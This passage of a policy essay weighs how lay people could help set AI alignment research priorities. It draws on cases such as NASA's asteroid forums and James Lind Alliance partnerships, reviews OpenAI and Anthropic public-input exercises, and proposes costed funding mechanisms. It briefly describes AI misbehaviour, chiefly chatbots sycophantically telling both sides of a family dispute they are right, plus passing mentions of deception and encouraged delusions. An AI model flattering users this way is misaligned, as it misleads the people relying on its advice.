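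Jones also objected in *What the public think about nanomedicine*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, pointing out that participants had strongly supported nanomedicine and that the consultation had not changed the amount of money in the call. The magazine's editor, Ann Mroz, replied that the article made clear the decision covered only one programme. The headline was misleading, but the public's ranking may still have mattered a great deal to theranostics researchers, who would probably have had to look for money elsewhere.

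Few examples connect a lay ranking to a funding call so directly. Jones, who sat on the project's steering committee, said at the time that he knew of no other public consultation that had tangibly determined research funding. However, the experts might have chosen the same two areas without the workshops, since they had also heard from researchers, doctors and companies. Jones said the public had given EPSRC something to think about "which was not obvious", but he also wrote that the claim that public engagement leads to better decisions still needed testing.

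### Two ways to catch an asteroid

NASA asked the public about asteroid strikes, which are closer to the worst AI risks because nobody alive has experienced one on a global scale. In 2014, it was planning to send a spacecraft to bring all or part of an asteroid into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could visit it. Option A was to capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across, and option B was to use robotic arms to pick up a boulder from an asteroid ten times as large.

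*How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) is an insider account of the project. Mahmud Farooque coordinated the network of universities, museums and think tanks that ran it, and Jason Kessler led the NASA programme that commissioned it. The network had proposed a pilot costing under $200,000. It held day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston that November, paid participants $100 each, and avoided recruiting people with connections to the space industry. CSPO's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* reports more than 250 participants in total, including those in a week-long online forum.

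Participants watched short videos, then worked through the options in small groups with a facilitator. They preferred option B by three to one, mainly because it would teach NASA more about technologies for deflecting a dangerous asteroid. They also discussed who should be in charge of defending the planet, and mentioned twice as many plausible difficulties as were in the background material. Support for leadership by NASA grew after they discussed what an impact would do. One participant recalled that every table opposed leaving the job to a private company, which might charge as much as the world would pay to survive.

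NASA chose option B. The forums were not among its formal criteria, but its leaders asked for a summary of the results before they decided. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, had expected the public to prefer option B because he thought it was the more logical choice, but he said that public support was perhaps "what pushed it over the threshold". He was speaking eight years later and agreed with the result, so his recollection is weak evidence that the forums changed the decision.

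The participants also had no chance to reject the mission. Scientists disagreed about whether it was worthwhile, and some at NASA worried that the forums would make the controversy worse. Kessler's team decided to ask how NASA should capture an asteroid, but not whether it should. The whole initiative ended in 2017. An alignment laboratory could restrict its questions in the same way by asking the public which of two monitors to use for a model, but not whether to build the model.

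NASA never repeated the exercise. Kessler says it was possible because his programme had a budget, support from senior managers and an instruction to work with unusual partners. Other American science agencies later paid for larger forums, but Farooque says none used them to inform decisions about programmes.

### Lay people and research methods

Some alignment research is about methods, such as how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Medicine also has research on methods, and the James Lind Alliance has helped set priorities there too. The Priority III partnership looked for the ten most important unanswered questions about rapid reviews, which summarise research faster than full systematic reviews.

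In *Sharing space at the research table*, Burke, Stewart and colleagues (2023) studied the five public partners on a 26-member steering group by observing meetings, reading 58 documents, and holding interviews and focus groups. Several partners doubted they had anything to offer. One said, "you can't bring a specific lived experience to methodology research".

The public partners contributed in other ways. When they asked what a rapid review was, the experts took an hour to answer and turned out to have no simple definition. The partners pressed for one that outsiders could understand, and the researchers eventually agreed on clearer wording. The partners also kept discussions from stalling. While the methodologists debated how to decide whether a question had already been answered, one partner argued that checking existing systematic reviews would be enough. One researcher was surprised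 by how often the partners thought about what the project could realistically finish.

This took a lot of support. Before each steering group meeting, the partners had a separate meeting where they could ask basic questions and compare notes. The project paid them, and each worked with a methodologist to check whether survey questions were relevant and clear. Their requests for clarity made the project miss some of its original deadlines. One researcher called them "official brakes" but thought they had improved the result.

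Burke and colleagues found much more evidence of changes to the process than to the final ranking. Their study does not show which of the ten questions, if any, would have been missing without the public partners. Most of the people who wrote the study, including the public partners, had also worked on the partnership. Three of the five public partners had served on earlier partnerships about research methods, so complete beginners might have needed even more help. But the study suggests that lay people can follow technical discussions about methods and improve them, even when they have no experience of the problem.

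### The Dutch National Research Agenda

The Netherlands tried something much broader in 2015, when a coalition of universities, research bodies and employers invited everyone in the country to send in questions for science. Technopolis Group's examples range from whether the universe is a computer to whether wind farms affect the weather. *Excellentie door verbinding*, the 2022 evaluation by Baele, Van der Meer and colleagues, counts 11,700 questions, about half from the general public and half from scientists. Critics suspected that some scientists had asked about their own subjects to attract money.

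Experts reviewed the questions, combined related ones into 140 broader questions and arranged these into 25 themes, called routes. One of the 140 was why biodiversity matters and how to preserve it, which almost any ecologist could claim to be working on. Technopolis Group concludes that the coalition had grouped the questions without choosing between them, so the agenda covered far more than any budget could pay for.

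Funding began in 2017, when the government financed eight starter projects worth up to €2.5 million each. In 2018 it gave the agenda to the Dutch Research Council (NWO), and the agenda's budget reached €130 million in 2020. According to Technopolis Group, 190 projects had received €200 million by the end of 2021, but most of the questions remained unaddressed.

Much of the funding was only loosely connected to what people had asked. In NWO's first call for large research teams, applicants could use the agenda as inspiration but did not have to address any of its questions. NWO later tightened the rules. But most of the leaders Baele and colleagues interviewed from the networks responsible for the 25 routes saw little or no link between their route's agenda and the projects that were funded. Applicants also complained that proposals that fitted a route well often lost, and that reviewers gave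 too much weight to conventional scientific excellence.

Baele and colleagues recommended that NWO choose the most urgent social problems and give organisations outside science an equal part in the choice. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, accepted their recommendations in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2022). The programme has continued and become more selective. IXA's *Interdisciplinary consortia for complex challenges* lists 12 themes for the 2026 round, each with €7.25 million. One theme is fact and fiction in the era of generative AI. Few people could have asked about that in 2015, 11 years before this round, and an alignment agenda would need updating much sooner than that.

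### What the technical cases have in common

In these four cases, people helped set priorities without having lived through the problem. They often asked what the work was for, who would control the result and whether outsiders could understand it. They seldom had to predict whether a project would succeed, because experts prepared the options or checked the proposals. Lay people could probably do the same for alignment research on future systems. They could say how much control they would give up for convenience, or which of two possible disasters they would rather researchers prevented, without having encountered a deceptive AI system.

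The medical evidence is a better guide for problems that people already experience, such as chatbots that encourage delusions. A panel on deception by future systems would resemble the nanomedicine workshops more than a patient group, so its members' preferences would matter more than their experience. People who have recovered from delusions have special knowledge of what chatbots can encourage, but not of future deception, so a balanced sample of the public would be easier to defend for that panel.

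Lay people's views were easiest to use when somebody had to make a decision and had only a few options. EPSRC was considering six areas for a funding call, and NASA was considering two designs for a mission it had already planned. The Dutch public could ask about anything, so experts and applicants had to decide which questions mattered. In all three cases, experts kept control of the final funding decisions.

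These four projects provide weaker evidence than the Quebec trial because none had a comparable group without lay people. The main accounts, except for the Dutch evaluation, also come from people who took part. EPSRC could have learned much more by asking its advisory team to rank the six areas before the workshops and again afterwards.

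## What AI companies have asked the public, and what they did with the answers

EPSRC and NASA asked the public for help with decisions they were about to make. AI companies have also consulted the public, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave. The answers could affect a model's behaviour, the tests a company runs for risks, or the research it pays for, and one can change without the others. For example, if people want a chatbot to admit uncertainty more often, its developer may only have to add a line to the model's instructions.

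### A public ranking of AI risks

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, ran the exercise that came closest to setting research priorities. It asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the aim was to find risks for which developers should build evaluations, which test what a model does or how it affects people.

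Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. They could also add statements for others to vote on. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The organisers ranked them by how often each one won and lost. On the platform they used, All Our Ideas, a score estimates the chance out of 100 that a statement will beat a randomly chosen rival. It is roughly

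100 × wins / (wins + losses),

so a statement that won 201 of its 300 comparisons would score 67.

| Rank | What participants wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and block answers to harmful questions | 64 |
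| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what it does | 63 |

Participants had written all five statements, so a vote on the organisers' list alone would have missed them. But broad statements have an advantage in this kind of vote. Almost anyone would choose AI that helps people over a particular test for racial bias, even though the test would be more useful to a researcher. The top statement also combines two wishes, so some people may have voted for it because they wanted better explanations of AI, and others because they feared depending on it.

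The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, followed by misuse. "Advanced AI", which included statements about systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. These averages are rough, because oversight and understanding had only five statements each. The organisers had removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the ranking doesn't show how many people agreed with those.

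Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One, who used ChatGPT every day, feared that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions, much as drivers with satellite navigation stop memorising routes. In response, the Collective Intelligence Project proposed measuring how often people believe false information from a chatbot, compared with the same information from a human source. It also proposed longer studies to check whether people who use chatbots lose skills.

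OpenAI had agreed to attend the meeting and to consider and respond to the findings, but not to act on them. In its response, it accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation but did not commit to a particular test, budget or date. It also pointed out that it had already discussed the problem in its GPT-4 documentation, so participants had confirmed a known concern.

The organisers had expected the ranking to inform evaluations and the criteria for releasing models. Andresen (2023) said it would in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's forum, and the Collective Intelligence Project promised the same in *Alignment Assemblies*. But *AI Risk Prioritization*, an account of the project's impact by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting platform, repeats the recommendations and names no evaluation that changed.

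OpenAI has changed its tests since then, probably for reasons unrelated to the participants' answers. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would stop checking before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, and would instead restrict political uses and look for violations after release. Participants had ranked misuse as the most worrying kind of risk, so this looks like a step away from what they wanted, although they had also asked companies to assess models after release. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on chatbots to its standard safety tests. That is close to the participants' top concern, but it came more than two years after the ranking and followed months of publicity about users in distress, which is a likelier cause.

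### Ten experiments in democratic input

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people. Teams could write their own question or choose from a list, which included whether chatbots should offer emotional support or give medical advice. The grants covered only questions about model behaviour, because OpenAI could test the answers by comparing a modified model with the original. The results were not binding, and OpenAI wrote that the answers mattered less than improving the process.

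OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied. Several of its lessons would also matter to anyone consulting the public about research. Many teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from one day to the next. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the reason.

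One of the ten projects, Recursive Public, asked people to set priorities for governing AI. Its partners were the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese group that runs online public discussions. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 70% of voters agreed with 307 of the 389 statements, and at least 90% agreed with 171 of them. For example, 77 people agreed and three disagreed that the public needs education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI.

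This makes agreement look easier than it is. Participants gave nothing up by agreeing with a statement, so they could support education, transparency and lower energy use without choosing between them. A funder with money for ten projects would learn little from a list of 307 popular priorities. The risk ranking at least made people choose between two statements. Some of the 389 statements may also have had very few votes. When Devine and colleagues kept only statements that had more than five votes and on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer, 250 remained.

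People agreed less on a narrower question, whether a chatbot's answers about subjects such as women's rights should depend on the country. In an international group of young people, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues suggest that people who agree on broad questions may disagree about specific decisions. However, in a Taiwanese group discussing the same question, 43 of 75 statements reached 70% agreement, so the level of agreement also depended on who took part.

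The participants were volunteers who had heard about the project through social media, newsletters and personal contacts. About half of the international group worked in or around AI, so some of them may not count as lay participants. The project was also not tied to any decision. vTaiwan's discussions traditionally lead to a decision by Taiwan's parliament, but this time the team sent the results to OpenAI, which had not promised to use them. Devine and colleagues recommended a follow-up about one concrete company decision, in which participants would have some power.

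After the grants, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to gather public views and use them to shape its models. This came closer than any of the other exercises to changing a research agenda, because the company assigned staff to work on how to collect and apply public opinion about a model's behaviour. But participants had not chosen that subject over others, such as detecting deception.

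### Public views on OpenAI's rules

The Collective Alignment work led to a study of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, and they did not have to read the Model Spec. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking.

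OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the model's earlier training on data about human preferences. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

To turn disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI used both an automated search and a researcher who read the participants' explanations. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a technology vendor's summary, describes three of the decisions:

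| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

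In these cases, OpenAI followed participants when they wanted an existing rule made clearer and refused when they wanted a different rule. The refusal may have been right, because participants judged one conversation at a time and couldn't see from that what happens when a campaign sends tailored messages to millions of voters. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they had no chance to reconsider after hearing this objection. The decision on erotica did call for research, but it is doubtful that public support was the reason, given OpenAI's earlier intention.

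In January 2026, OpenAI researchers used the same participants' answers to develop a way of measuring models. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated the criteria and wrote some of them. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The criteria include warning the manager about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype behind the request.

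A developer can score a model by how well its answers meet the criteria. In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, in about three-quarters of comparisons.

CoVal gives researchers a new test that lay people helped to write, though it is more a measure of whether a model's answers suit people than of whether the model is dangerous. Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria reflect the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and warn that a higher score is not always better. OpenAI is not obliged to change a model that scores badly.

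### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on the public's answers. It used a method called constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. The company invited the public to take part with the words "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

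*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries.

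An algorithm sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then gave each statement a consensus score:

(share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

If 88% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.75. If 95% of the larger group but only 50% of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.48, even though most participants support it. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

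*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. That is partly fair, because popular principles win, but the multiplication stops a large group from simply outvoting a smaller one. It protects only the groups the algorithm finds, so speakers of a minority language who were spread across both groups could still lose every vote.

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The company estimated that about half of the values overlapped. The public's version emphasized objective, balanced information and accessibility more. It also more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

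Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The public model showed less bias than the other across nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpful and harmless behaviour. When a user raised a contentious topic, the public model tended to reframe it positively, while the other model might refuse to answer.

This is the clearest measured effect of public input on a model, but the experiment can't show which principles caused it. The two constitutions differed in many ways, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

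The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic had no obligation to use that model's constitution for Claude. In March 2024, the company reported that it had drawn on the public input to add a principle to Claude 3's constitution about being understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. This was only one of the public constitution's 75 principles, but it changed a product that people used.

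### Forums and surveys

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. They met in small online groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted a human-like chatbot as long as users knew it was AI. This finding could guide a product designer, but it does little to help a researcher choose which alignment problem to work on.

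Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs ran a similar exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, on questions that included copyright, bias and the use of AI in public services. The ministry planned to use the results in a public ideas competition and in policy over the following year.

The largest recent exercise is a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, which Anthropic (2026) published the following June. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about dependence on AI for thinking, and 52% about misinformation. They mentioned misuse, such as crime and surveillance, more often than AI "going rogue". Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

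Dependence on AI had also featured in the top statement of the 2023 ranking. The two exercises used different methods and took place more than two years apart, so this concern seems fairly stable, even if opinions about particular rules change from day to day. But the people who worry about dependence may not be the most dependent. About a fifth of them said losing access to AI would disrupt them significantly, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Heavy users might therefore be among the last to ask for research on overreliance, although some may simply find AI useful.

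Anthropic responded to the survey by pointing to policy proposals it had recently announced, such as mandatory independent safety testing and government power to block dangerous releases. These fit the respondents' wish for accountability, but Anthropic only called them relevant to the findings and did not say the survey had prompted them. It named no research project that the answers had started or changed.

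### Whether research changed

None of these exercises seems to have changed what companies or funders paid alignment researchers to study, except that OpenAI hired people to work on public input. The search for such changes was limited to the organisers' and companies' accounts and some outside reporting. It did not include budgets, staffing records or grant decisions, where a change would be easiest to see. It also left out what followed Meta's forums, some overreliance tests since 2023, and government consultations in 2025 and 2026. A company may also have used the answers internally without saying so publicly.

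The participants had little opportunity to influence research. None of the exercises let them divide a budget between topics, or choose between tests for overreliance and better monitors for AI agents. Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Andresen that organisers could not ask the public what kinds of evaluations they would design. But a company could describe four possible evaluations and ask people which it should build first.

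## Ways to give lay people a part in setting the alignment agenda

Letting lay people choose which of four evaluations a company builds first would give them influence over one decision. A funder or laboratory could go further and let them write a list of research topics, vote on proposals or control part of the budget. Medical funders have done some of these things, so much of the procedure has already been worked out.

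The table gives rough costs for five mechanisms. It assumes that lay people receive £165 a day, the rate in *Team Science Camp R4 2026 Public contributor advert* (2026), and that staff cost £300 a day. Real rates vary by task, and UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research* gives a range from £13.80 to £495. The estimates leave out travel, venues and professional facilitators, so a large public event could cost several times as much.

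| Mechanism | Paid lay time | Staff time | Rough cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority setting partnership | 87–123 days | 72–186 days | £36,000–£76,000 | 12–18 months |
| Public deliberation on one funding call | 160 days (40 people for four days) | 100 days | £56,000 | Three or four months |
| Lay votes on a grant panel | 48 days (six people for eight days) | 10 days | £11,000 a round | One funding round |
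| Budget share for a lay-ranked list | None after the ranking | 20 days | £6,000, plus the cost of the list | The ranking, then one funding round |
| Standing lay panel | 144 days (12 people for 12 days) | 220 days | £90,000 a year | Permanent |

### A priority setting partnership for alignment

The James Lind Alliance's method would suit a limited subject, such as AI agents that act for people at work. A steering group of about 12 would send out a survey through unions, professional bodies and user groups, and people with experience of the subject would eventually agree on a Top 10 of research questions. These people could be employees who delegate tasks to agents, customers who have to deal with the agents, and IT staff who repair any damage.

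Two of the James Lind Alliance's rules would make a big difference in alignment. *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* says that researchers who are not clinicians can help but not vote, so alignment researchers would explain and check the questions without ranking them. The Alliance's guidebook (James Lind Alliance, 2021) also tells partnerships not to take money directly from a company that could profit from the results. An AI company therefore couldn't directly fund a partnership on its own products, which would rule out some of the richest possible sponsors.

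According to the guidebook, a coordinator would work one or two days a week, and an information specialist would spend 20 to 30 days on the survey answers. The estimate in the table also includes six lay members of the steering group, each working a day a month, and 15 lay people at the final workshop. The workload is hard to predict because the number of questions people submit varies widely. A partnership on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, while one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285.

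A partnership can finish too late to be useful, or publish a list that nobody adopts. Staley and colleagues found that lists did better with a committed sponsor, so an alignment partnership should find a funder before it opens the survey. It could also work faster. *Learning from JLA Evaluations* (Crowe, 2015) describes a one-day workshop on chronic kidney disease, but its organisers had to analyse people's answers on the spot and then persuade others to take the results seriously. Crowe also mentions that the eczema partnership published 14 priorities, listing patients', clinicians' and shared ones separately. Doing the same in alignment would let a funder see what lay people wanted before they compromised with professionals.

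### Turning a worry into a research question

The James Lind Alliance calls the analysis of survey answers the most complex and time-consuming part of the process. Many people respond with stories instead of the questions the survey asks for. In a partnership on the cancer mesothelioma, bereaved carers and a patient wrote about how much it helped to be able to phone a nurse or doctor. The partnership turned their answers into the question of whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety.

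None of the sample answers in the guidebook mentions hospital admissions. But a study needs an outcome to measure, and Crowe reports that surveys rarely provide one and hardly ever provide a comparison for the treatment. Whoever fills these gaps has a lot of influence over what researchers study.

An invented example shows how the process might work for alignment:

1. A woman writes that she and her brother fell out over selling their mother's house. A chatbot told her she was being perfectly reasonable, and she later found out that it had told him the same thing.
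2. The information specialist groups her answer with similar ones, such as a manager's complaint about an employee and a teenager's about his parents. The specialist combines them into one question: "How can developers stop chatbots from siding with whoever is talking to them?"
3. The specialist looks for existing research. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports tests of 13 AI assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The median rate was 50% when a simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion, and 79% when the user debated with it. These tests confirm that the problem exists, but they used contested topics, not family quarrels, and did not show how to solve it. The question stays on the list.
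4. Lay people and professionals vote, and the question reaches the Top 10.
5. Researchers meet some of the people who raised the problem and design a possible study. It would compare a model trained on both sides' accounts of the same disputes with a model that had ordinary training, and count how often each one told both sides they were right.
6. A funder issues a call offering up to £250,000 for research on reducing one-sided advice in personal disputes. Applicants must test every dispute from both sides and show that the model still agrees with people who have a good case.

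Without that last condition, a developer could succeed by making a chatbot that disagrees with everyone.

A specialist could easily rewrite the woman's worry as a request for better sycophancy benchmarks, which researchers already know how to build, and then nobody would study family disputes. Medical partnerships publish a spreadsheet that links each final question to the original answers, so outsiders can check the wording. An alignment funder could also show the draft call to people who answered the survey and ask whether it still addresses their problem.

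Some worries don't need research. When researchers had already answered a question, the dementia partnership passed it to a charity's communications team. An alignment partnership should likewise tell a company about problems the company could solve by changing a setting.

### A public deliberation tied to one funding call

A funder with a budget and a deadline could ask the public to choose between a few subjects, as EPSRC did for nanomedicine. The funder would write to randomly chosen households, then select about 40 of the people who replied to match the population in age, income, education and use of AI. They would meet over two weekends.

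On the first weekend, participants would read a page about each of six subjects. Each page would cover what goes wrong, what research might achieve, how likely researchers think it is to succeed and who else is paying for it. Participants would also question researchers who disagree with one another, including one who would spend the money on something else entirely. On the second weekend, each participant would divide an imaginary £100 between the subjects. They could also add a subject or leave one unfunded.

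The funder should say in advance how it will use the result. For example, it could promise to include the top two subjects in its call for proposals unless its scientific advisers find that too few teams could do the work, and to publish its reasons if it chooses other subjects.

The written material could bias participants toward the subject it describes most vividly. If the page on deception describes an AI system taking over a power grid, while the page on bad advice contains a bar chart, participants will probably favor deception. Researchers in each subject could check the other subjects' pages for exaggeration. A deliberation could also fail if the six subjects suit the funder's existing plans, so participants should be able to add subjects of their own.

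### Lay votes on a grant panel

NIHR's *2024 Information Pack* explains how an experienced funder recruits and prepares lay members. They apply for the role and attend an interview, but don't need a scientific background. They serve for three years at first, on committees of around 20 to 30 people, some of which meet up to four times a year for one or two days. New members only observe their first meeting, and an existing member acts as their buddy. Each proposal comes with a plain English summary, which saves a lot of reading because full applications to one NIHR programme run to 40 to 80 pages, according to *Assessing health research grant applications*.

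An alignment funder could put six lay members on a panel of 18 and have them score proposals on matters they can judge. Patients care about a study's relevance, the burden on participants, privacy and what researchers plan to measure, according to *Development of a standard form for assessing research grant applications*. In alignment, lay members might ask whether the problem affects anyone outside a laboratory, whether the study uses people's private conversations, and how anyone would know if it had worked.

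The larger the share of lay members in a group, the more their scores affect the average. PCORI (2013) used groups of four in which half the reviewers were lay people. If both lay reviewers scored a proposal one point worse than the scientists did, the average would move by half a point. If six lay members in a group of 18 did the same, it would move by a third of a point.

However, lay members may end up following the scientists. *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues) analysed 1,312 applications to PCORI from 2013 to 2015. Before discussion, patients gave an average score of 4.2 and scientists gave 4.9, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). After discussion, the scientists' earlier ratings of technical merit were the best predictor of every group's final scores, including the patients'. Patients may have deferred to the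 scientists, or sensibly concluded that a badly designed study would help nobody.

A funder could reduce deference by counting the scores lay members give before the discussion, or by letting them meet separately. At the National Multiple Sclerosis Society in the United States, a community committee discusses all applications and sorts them into three groups, with no quota for any group. *Incorporating community perspective in research funding* reports that the society's research staff then receive the results and the committee's comments.

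### Money reserved for a lay-ranked list

A funder could reserve part of its budget for questions that lay people have ranked. The ranking could come from a partnership or a deliberation, so the funder would not have to recruit anyone else. Researchers would still review the proposals, but only to check that the work was sound and addressed the question.

Consider an illustrative funder, with these assumptions:

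- It awards £10 million in a year, as 40 grants of £250,000.
- Lay people rank ten questions.
- If the funder reserves no money, the questions attract funding at the rate Tatum found for medical Top 10s, which was 17%.
- If it does reserve money, it receives enough good proposals on the listed questions.

If no money were attached to the list, fewer than two of the ten questions would attract funding (10 × 0.17 = 1.7). Tatum's figure covers many funders and lists of different ages, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen in alignment. If the funder reserved 20% of its budget for the list, the £2 million would pay for eight grants, one for each of the top eight questions. Researchers would choose the other 32 grants as before. Even at the highest estimate in the table, producing the list through a partnership would cost less than 1% of the budget.

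The effect on the agenda would be smaller if researchers had wanted to fund some of the same work. If they would have chosen three of the eight projects anyway, lay people would have redirected only five grants, worth £1.25 million, away from five projects that researchers preferred. The reserve improves the agenda only if the five new projects are more valuable than the five they replaced.

The funder could also undo the effect by cutting its ordinary spending on the listed topics, or by counting grants it had already planned towards the 20%. Publishing its past spending on each topic would make this easier to spot. Reviewers might also reject every proposal on the listed topics, and the money would return to the general budget. Carrying unspent money over to the next lay-ranked call would remove any incentive to do this. Researchers might describe their favourite projects as answers to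 a broad question, so some of the people who ranked the list should check whether the proposals address it.

### A standing lay panel

A laboratory or government institute could appoint 12 lay people for three years, choosing them by lot from volunteers so that managers couldn't pick the most agreeable ones. A third would leave each year. Four times a year, the members would spend a day reading and two days meeting. They would see what the research teams are working on, how much staff time and computing power each project uses, summaries of recent incidents, and ideas the teams have rejected.

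The panel needs the power to make at least one decision itself. Each year, it could choose a problem that researchers must investigate with a fixed amount of staff time and computing power. It could also publish an annual statement that the organisation may not edit.

Medicine has similar bodies. NIHR's prioritisation committees read briefs on possible research topics and choose which to prioritise. Frank and colleagues describe legally required advisory panels at PCORI that include patients. A parliament could require a government AI institute to have such a panel, which would make the panel harder to abolish. A company could close its own panel as easily as OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team.

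Confidentiality is a harder problem inside a company. Members who sign an agreement not to reveal the company's plans may be unable to tell anyone when it ignores their advice. They may also come to think like the staff they meet every few months, as the cancer patients on British research panels did. Replacing a third of the members each year would make this less likely, but members would leave just as they were learning how the company works.

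### Using AI to save time

Public consultation can be slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American officials consulted experts, patients and others about the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. AI systems could speed up a consultation by summarising what people want or speaking for them.

The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Participants then rank the leading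 statements and criticise the winner, which the system revises. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI-written statements to ones by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. That may be desirable, but a funder would have to decide whether it is.

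An alignment funder could use such a system to find out why people disagree about a topic. But the result could have the same weakness as Recursive Public's popular priorities, because people can agree on a statement without choosing between projects.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, when they had AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the agents agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, switched to a task that forced a choice, in which the agents had to divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. For AI and privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

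They then tested the method with 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes in random order:

- The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
- An agent interviewed the participant, then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- A single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a discussion.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated taking part themselves 7.6 on average, having an agent represent them 6.9, and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, and the effect sizes on the other two imply about 58% and 40%, so the advantage of having a representative is less certain than the 68% suggests.

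Each person in the experiment deliberated only with AI agents, which played all the other participants. People were evenly split between preferring an agent and preferring a discussion with other humans. Their ratings measure how they felt about the process, not whether they chose sensible budgets. They were also choosing between policies, and choosing between research projects could be harder.

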